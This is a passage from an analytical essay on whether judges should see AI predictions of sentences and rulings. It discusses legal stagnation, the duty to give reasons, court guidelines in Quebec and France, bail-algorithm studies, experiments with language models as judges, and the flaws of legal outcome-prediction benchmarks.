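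That comparison goes too far in one respect. Whether the man took the scooter is a matter of fact, and a court that convicts the wrong person has made a mistake. Settled law also leaves many questions with only one defensible answer. The argument applies where the judge has a real choice. Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three such situations in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). The facts may be of a kind the law never anticipated, the legal standard may be too imprecise to decide the case even when the facts are agreed, or the case may involve conflicting values that have no common measure. Choosing between five and seven months probably belongs in the last group, since the judge must weigh the owner's loss against the man's prospects.

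Valvoda and colleagues wrote mainly about legal systems where judgments create binding precedent, so the argument is weaker in China. They call the use of judgment prediction models in sentencing unethical, but they conclude that a machine should not replace a judge. That conclusion supports hiding predictions from judges only if a judge who sees a prediction will treat it as describing an outcome that is already fixed. This is plausible, but only observing how judges behave can settle it.

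### How predictions could hold the law still

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) separates the problems that better models could solve from those that would remain, and puts stagnation among the solvable ones. A model trained on past judgments relies on the past, whereas judges, especially in common law countries, reinterpret old precedents as society changes. The paper also cites a warning that legal datasets may go out of date when a higher court reverses a decision.

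The more judges defer to a predictor, the more it would keep the law from changing. Suppose courts have long given eight months for a theft like the one in the scooter case, and judges come to think that four is enough. The sentence falls to four if they ignore the software, but it stays at eight indefinitely if they follow it completely, because each new judgment repeats the old ones.

If each judge chooses a sentence halfway between four and the prediction, the sentence falls to six. Once the developer retrains the model on those sentences, it predicts six, and the judges give five. After another round they give four and a half. In this example, partial deference delays the change but doesn't prevent it, as long as somebody keeps retraining the model. If nobody does, the sentence stays at six.

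If judges follow a model's predictions, theft sentences could stay at six months without anyone deciding that they should. Defenders of showing judges these predictions can fairly reply that precedent and guidelines also slow legal change, and that people want law to be predictable. But a higher court has to give reasons when it overrules a precedent, and voters can remove a legislature that keeps an old rule.

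This leads to the problems that, according to Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, no technical advance would remove:

- **Centralized power.** Judges work separately and can check one another. A single system used by every court would weaken that check and give more influence to whoever runs it.
- **Brittleness.** One biased judge affects one courtroom, but a fault in shared software can spread quickly. They give land and contract law as areas where small errors could be devastating.
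- **Accountability.** It becomes harder to tell who is responsible for a decision. System administrators are also much less exposed than trial judges to the outcomes their tools produce.

The last point matters for policy as well as for single cases. Officials who choose the training data for a national sentencing tool in effect set sentencing policy, but they never appear in court or put their choice to a vote.

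However, these researchers write that refusing to use AI in courts could be a moral failure, like withholding a new medical treatment, and they name consistency between cases as one of its benefits. They call partial assistance the most sensible approach, but warn that the human may overestimate the tool and defer to it. They also recommend keeping a diversity of adjudicators, human or machine. A court could apply that by showing judges predictions from several independently built models, though models trained on the same judgments would tend to share the same faults.

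### The duty to give reasons

In an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues from due process that a decision must give reasons to count as a judgment. In his view, a court may bind the losing party only if a human judge has written a justification specific to the case, which the judge can defend and a reviewing court can examine. A statistical system cannot supply that justification, however accurate it is, because its outputs are correlations.

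De Oliveira's test is whether reasoning written by a human still decides the case, and he does not conclude that courts should ban AI. A judge who saw a prediction of "seven months" and then wrote a full justification might pass, which makes the test seem too easy. As with the risk score in Loomis, the written reasons could support the sentence without explaining why the judge chose it. Read strictly, as a duty to give the actual reasons, the argument counts against showing judges the prediction at all, or at least against showing it before they decide.

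Technology has also weakened the claim about correlations, which fits a system that returns only a charge and a number. Current language models can write pages of argument about the particular facts, and INACIA already drafts proposed rulings for Brazil's audit court. If such a draft is sound, De Oliveira can no longer object that it lacks case-specific reasons and must rely on the requirement that the author be human.

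A ruling from Quebec gives that requirement some support. In 2026 the province's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on legal authorities that did not exist. According to Administrative Law Matters, a legal blog, the judge thought it obvious that parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that arbitrator to make the decision, though the judge accepted that clerks and colleagues may help with drafting. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* gives a narrower account, in which the invented authorities had undermined the integrity of the process and the use of AI was not in itself the issue. The ruling is therefore weak evidence against an assistant whose citations are real.

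Jonathan Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. That is a guess about litigants, and not everyone shares the preference for human judges. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarizes an article in which Zoe McCallum argues that AI knows the whole law and does not let the time of day affect its decisions.

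Downes replies that humans sense countless variations in a case that they cannot name or explain. This defence of human judges is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons, because a factor that a judge cannot name cannot appear in the judgment, and the losing party cannot contest it.

### Quebec's guidelines and France's ban

The courts of Quebec have adopted rules close to this view. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited decisions that did not exist. The defendants have appealed, and National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* notes that nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. The episode still helped create a sense of urgency among judges who were already working on rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

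The chief judges of Quebec's four levels of court signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (guidelines on judges' use of generative AI) on 31 August 2026. The guidelines say that judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting the reasons. Judges also should not use it to obtain outside information that could influence the decision and that the parties have had no chance to debate, a description that fits a predicted sentence well.

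Quebec's judges may still use AI for some tasks under strict conditions. It may correct the language of a text other than a draft judgment, or build a chronology from facts the judge has already identified. It may also summarize who said what in testimony and in what order, but the judge decides what is relevant. An optional checklist asks judges whether they formed their own analysis before opening the tool and kept a record of it. Green praised a similar step as a safeguard for algorithmic advice, but Quebec's judges get no advice on the outcome even after forming their own analysis.

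In the announcement, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges base these limits on the principle that judging is a deeply human act that generative AI cannot perform, even in part. The rule on outcomes should therefore remain even if AI tools stop inventing citations, although the courts will review the guidelines periodically and see potential in specialized, approved tools.

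The text has two weaknesses as a ban. It describes itself as a set of recommendations, although it also says judges must not use AI to determine an outcome. It covers generative AI, so a classifier that only picks a charge from a list may fall outside it.

Other courts have moved in the same direction. In October, the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, sorted uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited (Vernier, *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, 2026). The Australian federal judge Emilios Kyrou said in July that judges there generally may not use generative AI to make decisions (MLex, *Australian judge warns against AI use in decision-making*, 2026). India's draft ban goes further than these on prediction itself.

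France's ban has a different purpose. Its justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule, reasoning that such profiling could expose judges to pressure or encourage litigants to look for a favourable court.

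The French rule therefore binds law firms, companies and researchers as well as courts, but only when they use those names. A company could not publish a forecast of how a named Paris judge will rule on asylum claims. But the law would not stop a judge from reading a prediction by a system like RLJP, which works from the facts without using the judge's identity. Quebec's guidelines instead restrict what judges look at and leave everyone else free to predict judgments.

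### Enforcing a ban

Any judge with a phone can describe a case to a chatbot and ask what sentence is usual. By 2024, several judges of Quebec's Superior Court were already using AI tools on their own, without oversight, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) noted that some judges may be using generative AI without realizing it, since ordinary software increasingly includes it.

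People discover cases invented by AI by looking up the citations. A judge who asks AI to predict a sentence and then writes the reasons unaided leaves no such evidence in the judgment. A ban is therefore more likely to catch careless drafting than the influence of predictions on judges' decisions, which worries its supporters.

The Superior Court first responded by supervising judges' use of AI. From December 2025 to March 2026, it gave 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of its bench, nine AI assistants for tasks such as translation, legislative research and citation (Superior Court of Québec, *AI Pilot Project Report*, 2026). If judges are going to use AI anyway, an approved tool at least lets the court keep records and control where confidential data goes.

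The difficulty of policing a ban is a weaker objection than it looks. The rule against judges discussing a case privately with one side is also hard to police, but most judges obey it because they accept the reason. A ban can also reliably stop a court from buying a predictor for all its judges, which is how predictions would come to influence thousands of cases in the same direction.

### If the tool becomes very accurate

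Suppose a system matched the prison terms that courts would have given unaided as often as RLJP matches charges, in 96 cases out of 100. The argument that a forecast is not a legal reason would then be weaker wherever the law values parity between offenders, because the forecast would be good evidence of what parity requires. The argument would be just as strong when deciding guilt, because what other courts did in other cases proves nothing about the defendant.

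The contrast with a diagnosis would matter less in routine cases. If nearly every judge would impose a seven-month sentence, it makes little practical difference whether the right answer existed before the judge decided. In the situations Alston and Lehr describe, the tool might correctly predict what most judges would choose, but the judge would still have to decide whether that choice was right.

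Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues expect better models to ease the problem of stagnation, but this seems doubtful for judgment predictors. Their accuracy is measured by agreement with the courts, so a system that moved ahead of the courts would count as less accurate. Greater accuracy would probably make stagnation worse, because judges would have more reason to defer. The concerns about centralized power and accountability would remain. So would the objection based on the duty to give reasons, if that duty requires the judge's own reasons.

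In an essay summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas A. Smith accepts that it is often rational to defer to advice that is reliably better than one's own judgment. But such deference, repeated over a career, may erode the abilities that human control depends on, especially in institutions that require a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation. Telling judges to be braver will not help, because each decision to defer was sound.

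A court could reduce this risk by withholding the prediction in a random share of cases. Judges would keep practising, and the court could use those judgments, which the tool had not influenced, to measure its accuracy and retrain it. But some defendants would go without the tool's help, which is hard to justify if the tool is as good as this scenario assumes.

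## The view that the judge's last word adds error

Both sides of the argument so far want to protect the judge's own decision, but a third group sees it as another source of mistakes. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 cases out of 100, and the judge overrides it in 20. If the judge picks those 20 no better than chance, the tool would have been right in 16 of them. A judge who is right 70% of the time gets 14 right, so the total falls from 80 to 78. Overrides help only if the judge can spot the cases where the tool is likely to be wrong or knows something its data lack. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges who received a risk score did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

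The argument holds only if judges often err on their own and there is a standard for counting their errors. Such a standard is much harder to find than judges who often err.

### Unaided judges

Some courts assign cases at random, so over time two judges in the same court hear a similar mix of people. If one grants asylum far more often than the other, the gap must come from the judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that studies of asylum and immigration cases have found extreme variation of this kind. Some judges are also more likely to decide a case one way if they decided the previous one the other way, which suggests they commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results is due to end.

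Judges are also prone to anchoring, in which a number mentioned early pulls a later estimate toward it. If the prosecutor asks for fourteen months for the man with the scooter, the judge might settle on nine, whereas a request for eight might have led to six. Both experiments with judges and studies of real cases have found this effect. This is a problem for using predictions as an aid, because a predicted seven months is also an anchor, and a judge who has seen it is not an independent check on it.

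Judges' votes also vary with their politics. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes a study of 26 appeal judges who later joined the US Supreme Court. The judge whose earlier opinions used the most Republican phrasing was 23 percentage points more likely to vote conservative than the judge whose opinions used the most Democratic phrasing.

Differences between judges are not always errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a strict bail judge may prefer to risk jailing a harmless person, while a lenient one may prefer to risk releasing a dangerous one. Differences are more clearly errors in asylum cases, because the legal test is meant to be the same for everyone. If judges with similar caseloads decide very differently, some applicants got the wrong answer, though the gap does not show which ones.

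### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

The best-known attempt to count judges' errors is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied decisions in New York City on whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. Errors are easier to identify in these bail decisions because the law lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Sentencing also has other aims, so a long sentence for a low-risk offender may not be a mistake.

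They trained an algorithm on recorded facts such as the current charge and criminal history. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and estimates how likely a defendant is to misbehave if released. The predicted misbehavior is mainly missing a court date, though they call it crime.

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so there is no outcome to compare when the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed. Jailed defendants may also differ from released ones in ways that are missing from the data, such as having a gang tattoo that the judge noticed.

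Random assignment solves part of the problem because it gives each judge defendants who are alike on average. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and remove the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest. That leaves 70 people, as many as the strict judge released. If 14 of the strict judge's 70 missed court and only 10 of the algorithm's did, the algorithm chose better, and nobody had to guess what a jailed person would have done.

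This comparison cannot cover the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues ran simulations for them under different assumptions about how much the judges knew that was missing from the data.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that the algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without raising crime. Either way, it could also have reduced racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges took their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the riskiest people first. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, so they tended to release high-risk people on minor charges and jail low-risk people on serious ones.

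The researchers also trained a model to predict what the judges would decide, and following its predictions would have led to less crime than the judges' own decisions did. This is probably because the model learned the judges' usual practice without their inconsistency. The result weakens the reply to Green that a predictor trained on judges' decisions cannot be better than judges. It can be better if the judges' errors are scattered, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share.

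Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, reanalyzed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where those mistakes occur gives better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Using it for every decision gives ambiguous results, which depend on how one weighs a missed court date against an unnecessary night in jail. This supports removing the judge's last word in some bail cases, but not in all.

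The choice of tool also matters. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges working alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score based on nine factors. The recommendations contained more errors than the judges' decisions and too often called for cash bail when it was unnecessary.

The larger weakness is that the gains are simulated, since no judge in the study followed the algorithm's advice. They also concern an event that a clerk can record, whereas no such record can show whether a criminal sentence was right.

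*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) accepts that the correct sentence is unknown and uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every language model it tested deviated less from that average than the judges themselves did. This shows only that the models are consistent, not that their sentences are more accurate. If five judges give three, five, seven, nine and eleven months, the average is seven, so a rule that always gives seven months would beat four of them and tie with the fifth.

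### Language models in the judge's seat

Researchers can also get a benchmark by writing a case whose right answer they fix beforehand. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have done this twice with cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026, first posted in January 2025) tested GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on an appeal based on a real war crimes trial. A military commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether he was guilty even if he had not specifically directed his help toward the crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had put the case to 31 judges in four versions. The precedent either supported the conviction or pointed to reversal, and the defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal.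 Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from their reported results.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% |
| Points to reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 80% |
| Points to reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 72% |

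In the first two rows, the law is the same and only the defendant's character differs. The judges' rate of upholding the conviction changed by 60 percentage points between those rows, and the model's by four. Overall, the judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent weighed against it.

Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly seems generous, because the model still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal. Each percentage for the judges is based on about eight people, and the precedents were only persuasive, so no judge had to follow them. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for GPT-4o to process at once, so it worked from its own summaries of them.

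The researchers also tried to make the model behave like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's good works but dismissed them. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction in every version of the case, so it missed how the judges' decisions changed between versions. Its own decisions in this case were steadier than the judges'.

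The second experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested newer models on an ordinary civil dispute that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court puts her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

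Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to mean the state where both people lived. The experiment varied the court's state, the place of the accident and which of the two people deserved more sympathy, which makes eight versions.

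The judges followed the law in 52% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Older models were less reliable. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's rule. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

The judges' score may be too low. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since the materials give judges several reasons to depart from the law of the parties' shared home state. They also suspect that many judges disliked the cap. Judges applied it in 31% of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law called for 46%. In the South Dakota version where the law would have cut a sympathetic plaintiff's award to a third, only 18% applied it.

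Whether that counts as error depends on what one wants from a judge. A supporter of the machine can argue that judges should not ignore a cap that a legislature enacted. But in 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down for violating the right to a jury trial. Its reason was different from the one that seems to have influenced the judges, but the ruling shows that courts can strike down laws as well as apply them.

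The test cases are also much tidier than real ones. The facts are settled, the lawyers on each side set out their arguments in writing, and nobody has to decide whether a witness is lying. The judges had about an hour in the first experiment and 50 minutes in the second, and they had no clerks or colleagues to help, so they may do better in their real work. Running GPT-5 200 times is closer to asking one judge 200 times than to asking 200 judges.

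In both experiments the models applied the law strictly, as law students had when they decided the war crimes case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He expects judges to rely on AI behind the scenes but not to give way to it, and in a close case he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

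### Judging the output, and access to a decision

A well-known argument in legal scholarship is that people should judge an AI judge by its output, since nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either and the parties see only the opinion. A court system could ask experienced lawyers to compare opinions by human judges and by a machine, and accept the machine if its opinions persuade them at least as well. The test is persuasion because experts disagree about the correct answer in hard cases, where a test is most needed.

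Much like De Oliveira, Afrouzi replies in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that accurate correlations are no substitute for the reasons a valid judgment needs. Posner makes the related point that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer.

The experiments suggest that people have unstated motives too. The defendant's character seems to have influenced the judges in the war crimes case, yet none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of the 31 gave reasons that contradicted their own decision. If unstated motives disqualify a machine, they also count against many judges.

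GPT-5's opinions were clear and well written, and a model that writes equally well when it is wrong could pass a test based on persuasion. The test therefore works best when the lawyers on the panel have time to check the record as well as the prose.

The other argument for letting a machine decide is that it could widen access to justice. In *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, Benjamin Alarie, a law professor who founded a company that predicts tax rulings, discusses with Tews (2026) how AI could make the legal system more accessible. Whether a machine matches a careful human judge is irrelevant to someone who cannot afford to bring a case. A landlord who keeps a €600 deposit often gets to keep it because a lawyer would cost the tenant more. A cheap machine decision that is right most of the time would clearly be an improvement for the tenant, but less clearly for a landlord who had good reason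 to keep the money.

Even if AI makes courts cheaper to use, people may not feel they have received justice. Mystal (2026) argues in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* that a machine cannot give people the sense that somebody listened to them. He also reports a 2025 survey experiment in which Black participants gave judges who consulted AI higher fairness ratings than white and Hispanic participants did, though every group preferred judges who relied on their own expertise. He finds the Black participants' higher ratings understandable, given how American courts have treated Black defendants, but expects AI trained on those courts' decisions to repeat their bias.

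### A machine first and a human on appeal

Few people who hold this view would abolish the human judge. The more practical proposal is to let AI decide small claims and have a human hear any appeal, so humans would keep final authority only in cases that someone appeals. Private arbitration may adopt AI decisions first, since the parties can agree to them by contract, and the American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform.

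Estonia is the usual example. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for small claims, and other outlets repeated the story. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) said that a human would be able to revise its decisions. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* said that the limit was €7,000 and that decisions could be appealed to a human judge. Mystal's article of April 2026 still says that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims.

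In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* and said that the public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts.

That procedure is probably the closest match to what the story described. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), a creditor can use it to claim up to €8,000 online. Software prepares the payment order from the information the parties supply, while court staff check matters such as jurisdiction and whether the debtor received the papers. The order can be enforced like a judgment. These matters are a large part of the courts' work. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* lists 31,120 of them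 for that year, compared with 37,538 civil cases.

In Estonia's expedited payment order procedure, neither an AI nor a person weighs the evidence. If the debtor raises no substantial objection, the creditor gets the order. The procedure is therefore a fair test of what happens when a court offers human judgment only to people who ask for it, and the results are not encouraging. The Baltic News' *Payday lenders do not fear collapse after courts stop processing payment orders* reports that judges complained that many of the loans had broken the principles of responsible lending, which the procedure gave them no way to examine. The courts stopped using it for payday loans, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*.

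A supporter of AI judges can fairly answer that the fault was that nothing was checked, and that software that read the loan contracts might have caught the problem. Estonia is moving that way. In a justice ministry presentation, *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, Lauri lists AI checks on responsible lending before a consumer credit claim reaches a judge, with AI drafts of judgments as the next step. Lauri also calls human oversight essential.

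Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, said in 2020 that AI might one day handle standard matters from beginning to end, with humans stepping in only for disputes or appeals. The payday loan cases show the risk of relying on appeals, because people who are short of money, or who don't know that a lender has broken the rules, are unlikely to object even when the machine is wrong. A court that adopted this approach could have human judges review a random sample of unappealed decisions. This would cost far less than hearing every case, and it would show how often people accept a wrong decision.

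## How well the tools predict judgments not yet made

If a tool errs in one case out of a hundred, a judge can follow it most of the time and do little harm. If it errs in forty, finding those errors may take the judge as long as deciding every case unaided. Defenders of assisted prediction therefore need either an accurate tool or a very watchful judge. People who would remove the judge's final say need accuracy even more, since their argument works only if the tool errs less often than the judge would. Accuracy matters least to people who would keep predictions away from judges, although they can cite a weak tool's errors as a practical objection alongside their principled ones.

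RLJP's 96% on charges doesn't show that this part of the problem is solved, because the score, like most in the field, comes from a test that is easier than predicting a judgment.

### Facts written after the decision

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023, 78 of them on Chinese courts. Most of the 171 papers gave a model the statement of facts from a finished judgment and had it predict the outcome of that same judgment. Only 12 used information available before the court decided.

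A judge's statement of facts is a poor substitute for that information. The parties give competing accounts, witnesses change theirs at the hearing, and the court decides whom to believe. The judge then writes down the facts that matter under the rules the court has chosen to apply. Suppose the man with the scooter says he thought somebody had abandoned it. Before the judgment, the file contains both his account and the owner's. The statement of facts, written after the court has decided to convict him, says that he stole the scooter. A model that predicts "theft" from this statement has been given the answer to the only disputed question, which was whether he thought the scooter was abandoned.

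*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which a Chinese landlord sued a restaurant for unpaid rent. The tenant produced a closure notice and a chat record as evidence that the restaurant had moved out on 31 May 2023. The judge found that it had not left before 7 July and so owed rent for June. Once that finding is written into the judgment, the text already contains the answer about June.

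The European Court of Human Rights publishes a summary of the facts in some cases soon after the complaint arrives. In 2021, Medvedeva and colleagues tested models on these early summaries and on the facts in final judgments. Their best model scored an F1 of 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries.

This is the F1 that Valvoda and colleagues used, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of predictions that are right and R (recall) is the share of real instances found. Suppose the court finds violations in 50 complaints, and a model predicts violations in 40, of which 30 are correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60, and its F1 is about 0.67.

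Some of the fall from 0.92 to 0.64 may have happened because early summaries can lack facts that later affected the outcome. That part of the fall would not be evidence of cheating, but the lower score would still matter to anyone who needs a forecast at that stage.

The 12 suitable papers reported accuracy between 56% and 79%. The top figure came from a model of asylum decisions that also used the weather and news trends. Two models of the US Supreme Court reached 70%, but always predicting a win for the party that brought the appeal is right nearly 68% of the time, according to *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025). These results stop in 2023 and come from models much weaker than current ones.

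### Wording that gives the outcome away

Sometimes the text reveals the outcome more directly. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, uses set phrases in its decisions. According to Zambrano, it typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects the appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the lower ruling. Models trained on these texts have reached reported accuracies of 97% and more, much of which could come from detecting these phrases.

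Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much such wording helps. They took 33,158 claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, and trained models to predict whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way. The models read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. A language model wrote the summaries from the judgments and was told to leave out the outcome.

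The best model that the researchers could inspect used 5,000 three-word phrases. Another language model flagged 200 of these (4%), such as "claimant failed to", as likely to give away the result. The researchers then varied which phrases the first model could use. Macro-F1, given here out of 100, is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes.

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
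| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| All phrases in training, with the 200 hidden in the test | 60.85 |
| Every phrase except the 200, in training and test | 61.62 |
| Only the 200 phrases | 56.07 |
| Law doctoral students reading the same summaries | about 51 |

A model using only the 200 phrases outperformed the law students, so a model can do well here without weighing the legal merits. But removing the phrases before training lowered performance by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that cleaned judgments still contain a useful signal and that the problem is "not a death knell" for the field.

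That conclusion seems half right. The list of 200 phrases was rough. In a sample of 30, the language model's choices matched a law professor's for 53% of the phrases and a doctoral candidate's for 67%. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, so the worker would have used it from the start. The list surely missed other hints. Deleting phrases also cannot restore facts that a judge left out or turn the judge's findings back into two disputed accounts.

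### Tests on earlier material

Researchers have since tested language models on information closer to what a lawyer has before judgment. Liu and colleagues gave models the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence from 657 Chinese civil cases, and asked them to predict whether the court would grant each claim in full, in part or not at all. Always answering "in full" would have been right for 38.7% of claims. GPT-4o was right for 50.67% using the evidence and 55.77% using the judge's statement of facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right for 50.80% and 56.44%, respectively.

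The gap of five or six points is much smaller than the one at the European Court. But the test probably understates the gap, because the evidence lists came from the judgments, where the judge had already described what each item was supposed to prove. The models were also from 2024, and even with the judge's own facts they were wrong on more than four claims in ten.

A newer model did no better on a different task. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the outcomes of 810 French decisions from the facts section, with the ruling removed. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 44.2%, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common outcome. The test was harsh because most of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly, so the facts reveal less about the outcome than they would at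 a trial. Ovcharov also switched off Sonnet 5's extended reasoning. The strongest current models might do considerably better if allowed to reason at length.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which followed 102,721 American civil cases through 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, the researchers' model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date, compared each case only with cases that had already ended, and tested the model on the most recent fifth of the sample. The model was right 61% of the time. Plaintiffs lost 44% of all the cases, so always predicting a loss would have been right less often.

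This measures forecasting more fairly than any score on finished judgments, though a settlement is not a court's decision and the results may not hold for criminal sentences. Lera and colleagues also found that more information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in cases that were already predictable but added little in the others. A tool given more information may therefore help the judge least in the hardest cases.

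Language models pose a further problem because they may have read about the case during training. *TEMPO* (2026), a paper on forecasting past events without later knowledge, describes a model asked to forecast the outcome of Carol Luther's claim for disability benefits as of 4 June 2018. Three of the six items the model offered as evidence had later dates: a district court ruling, an appeal ruling and a petition to the US Supreme Court. Both rulings went against her, yet she won, so the model may have invented or confused some of these items.

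Models may remember decisions from their training data, but this does not always distort the results much. Ovcharov compared decisions from before 2024 with decisions from 2025 onwards, across several tasks. Every model did slightly worse on the recent decisions, but the models that could not have seen them lost no more than the rest. Testing on new cases, as RLJP does with its second dataset, guards against memory but does not solve the problem of facts that a judge wrote after deciding.

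### What counts as a wrong prediction

The labels record only what courts did, so a model "error" in any of these tests is a prediction that differs from the court's decision, whether or not the prediction is legally wrong.

Posner and Saran's results show that a model can follow the law and still predict judges' decisions poorly. In the case of the injured passenger, the judges followed the law 52% of the time. A model that always followed it would agree with them equally often, so a benchmark built from their decisions would score it about as well as a coin toss. Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o's stricter use of the law in the war crimes case made it a better or worse judge.

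The tools' accuracy matters for the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a judge's final authority mitigates "data biases or model errors". RLJP predicts prison terms with 54.72% accuracy, so about 453 predictions in 1,000 differ from what the court did. Nothing marks which ones they are, so the judge has to work out each sentence independently to find them. A judge who caught half of the 453 and followed the tool on the rest would still adopt about 226 of them.

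Some of the 453 mismatches would do no harm, because the tool may have picked a lawful sentence that the court happened not to choose. The 547 matches can also include errors. If the courts made a legal mistake in 50 of the 1,000 cases, and the tool matched those as often as the others, it would repeat about 27 of the mistakes, and each would count as a success on the benchmark.

A judge's final authority protects better against model error than against data bias. A judge may well notice a model error that produces an odd result, such as four years for the scooter. But when the tool accurately reproduces a bias in its training data, the result looks normal because it matches what local courts usually do, and a judge who learned sentencing in those courts has little reason to question it.

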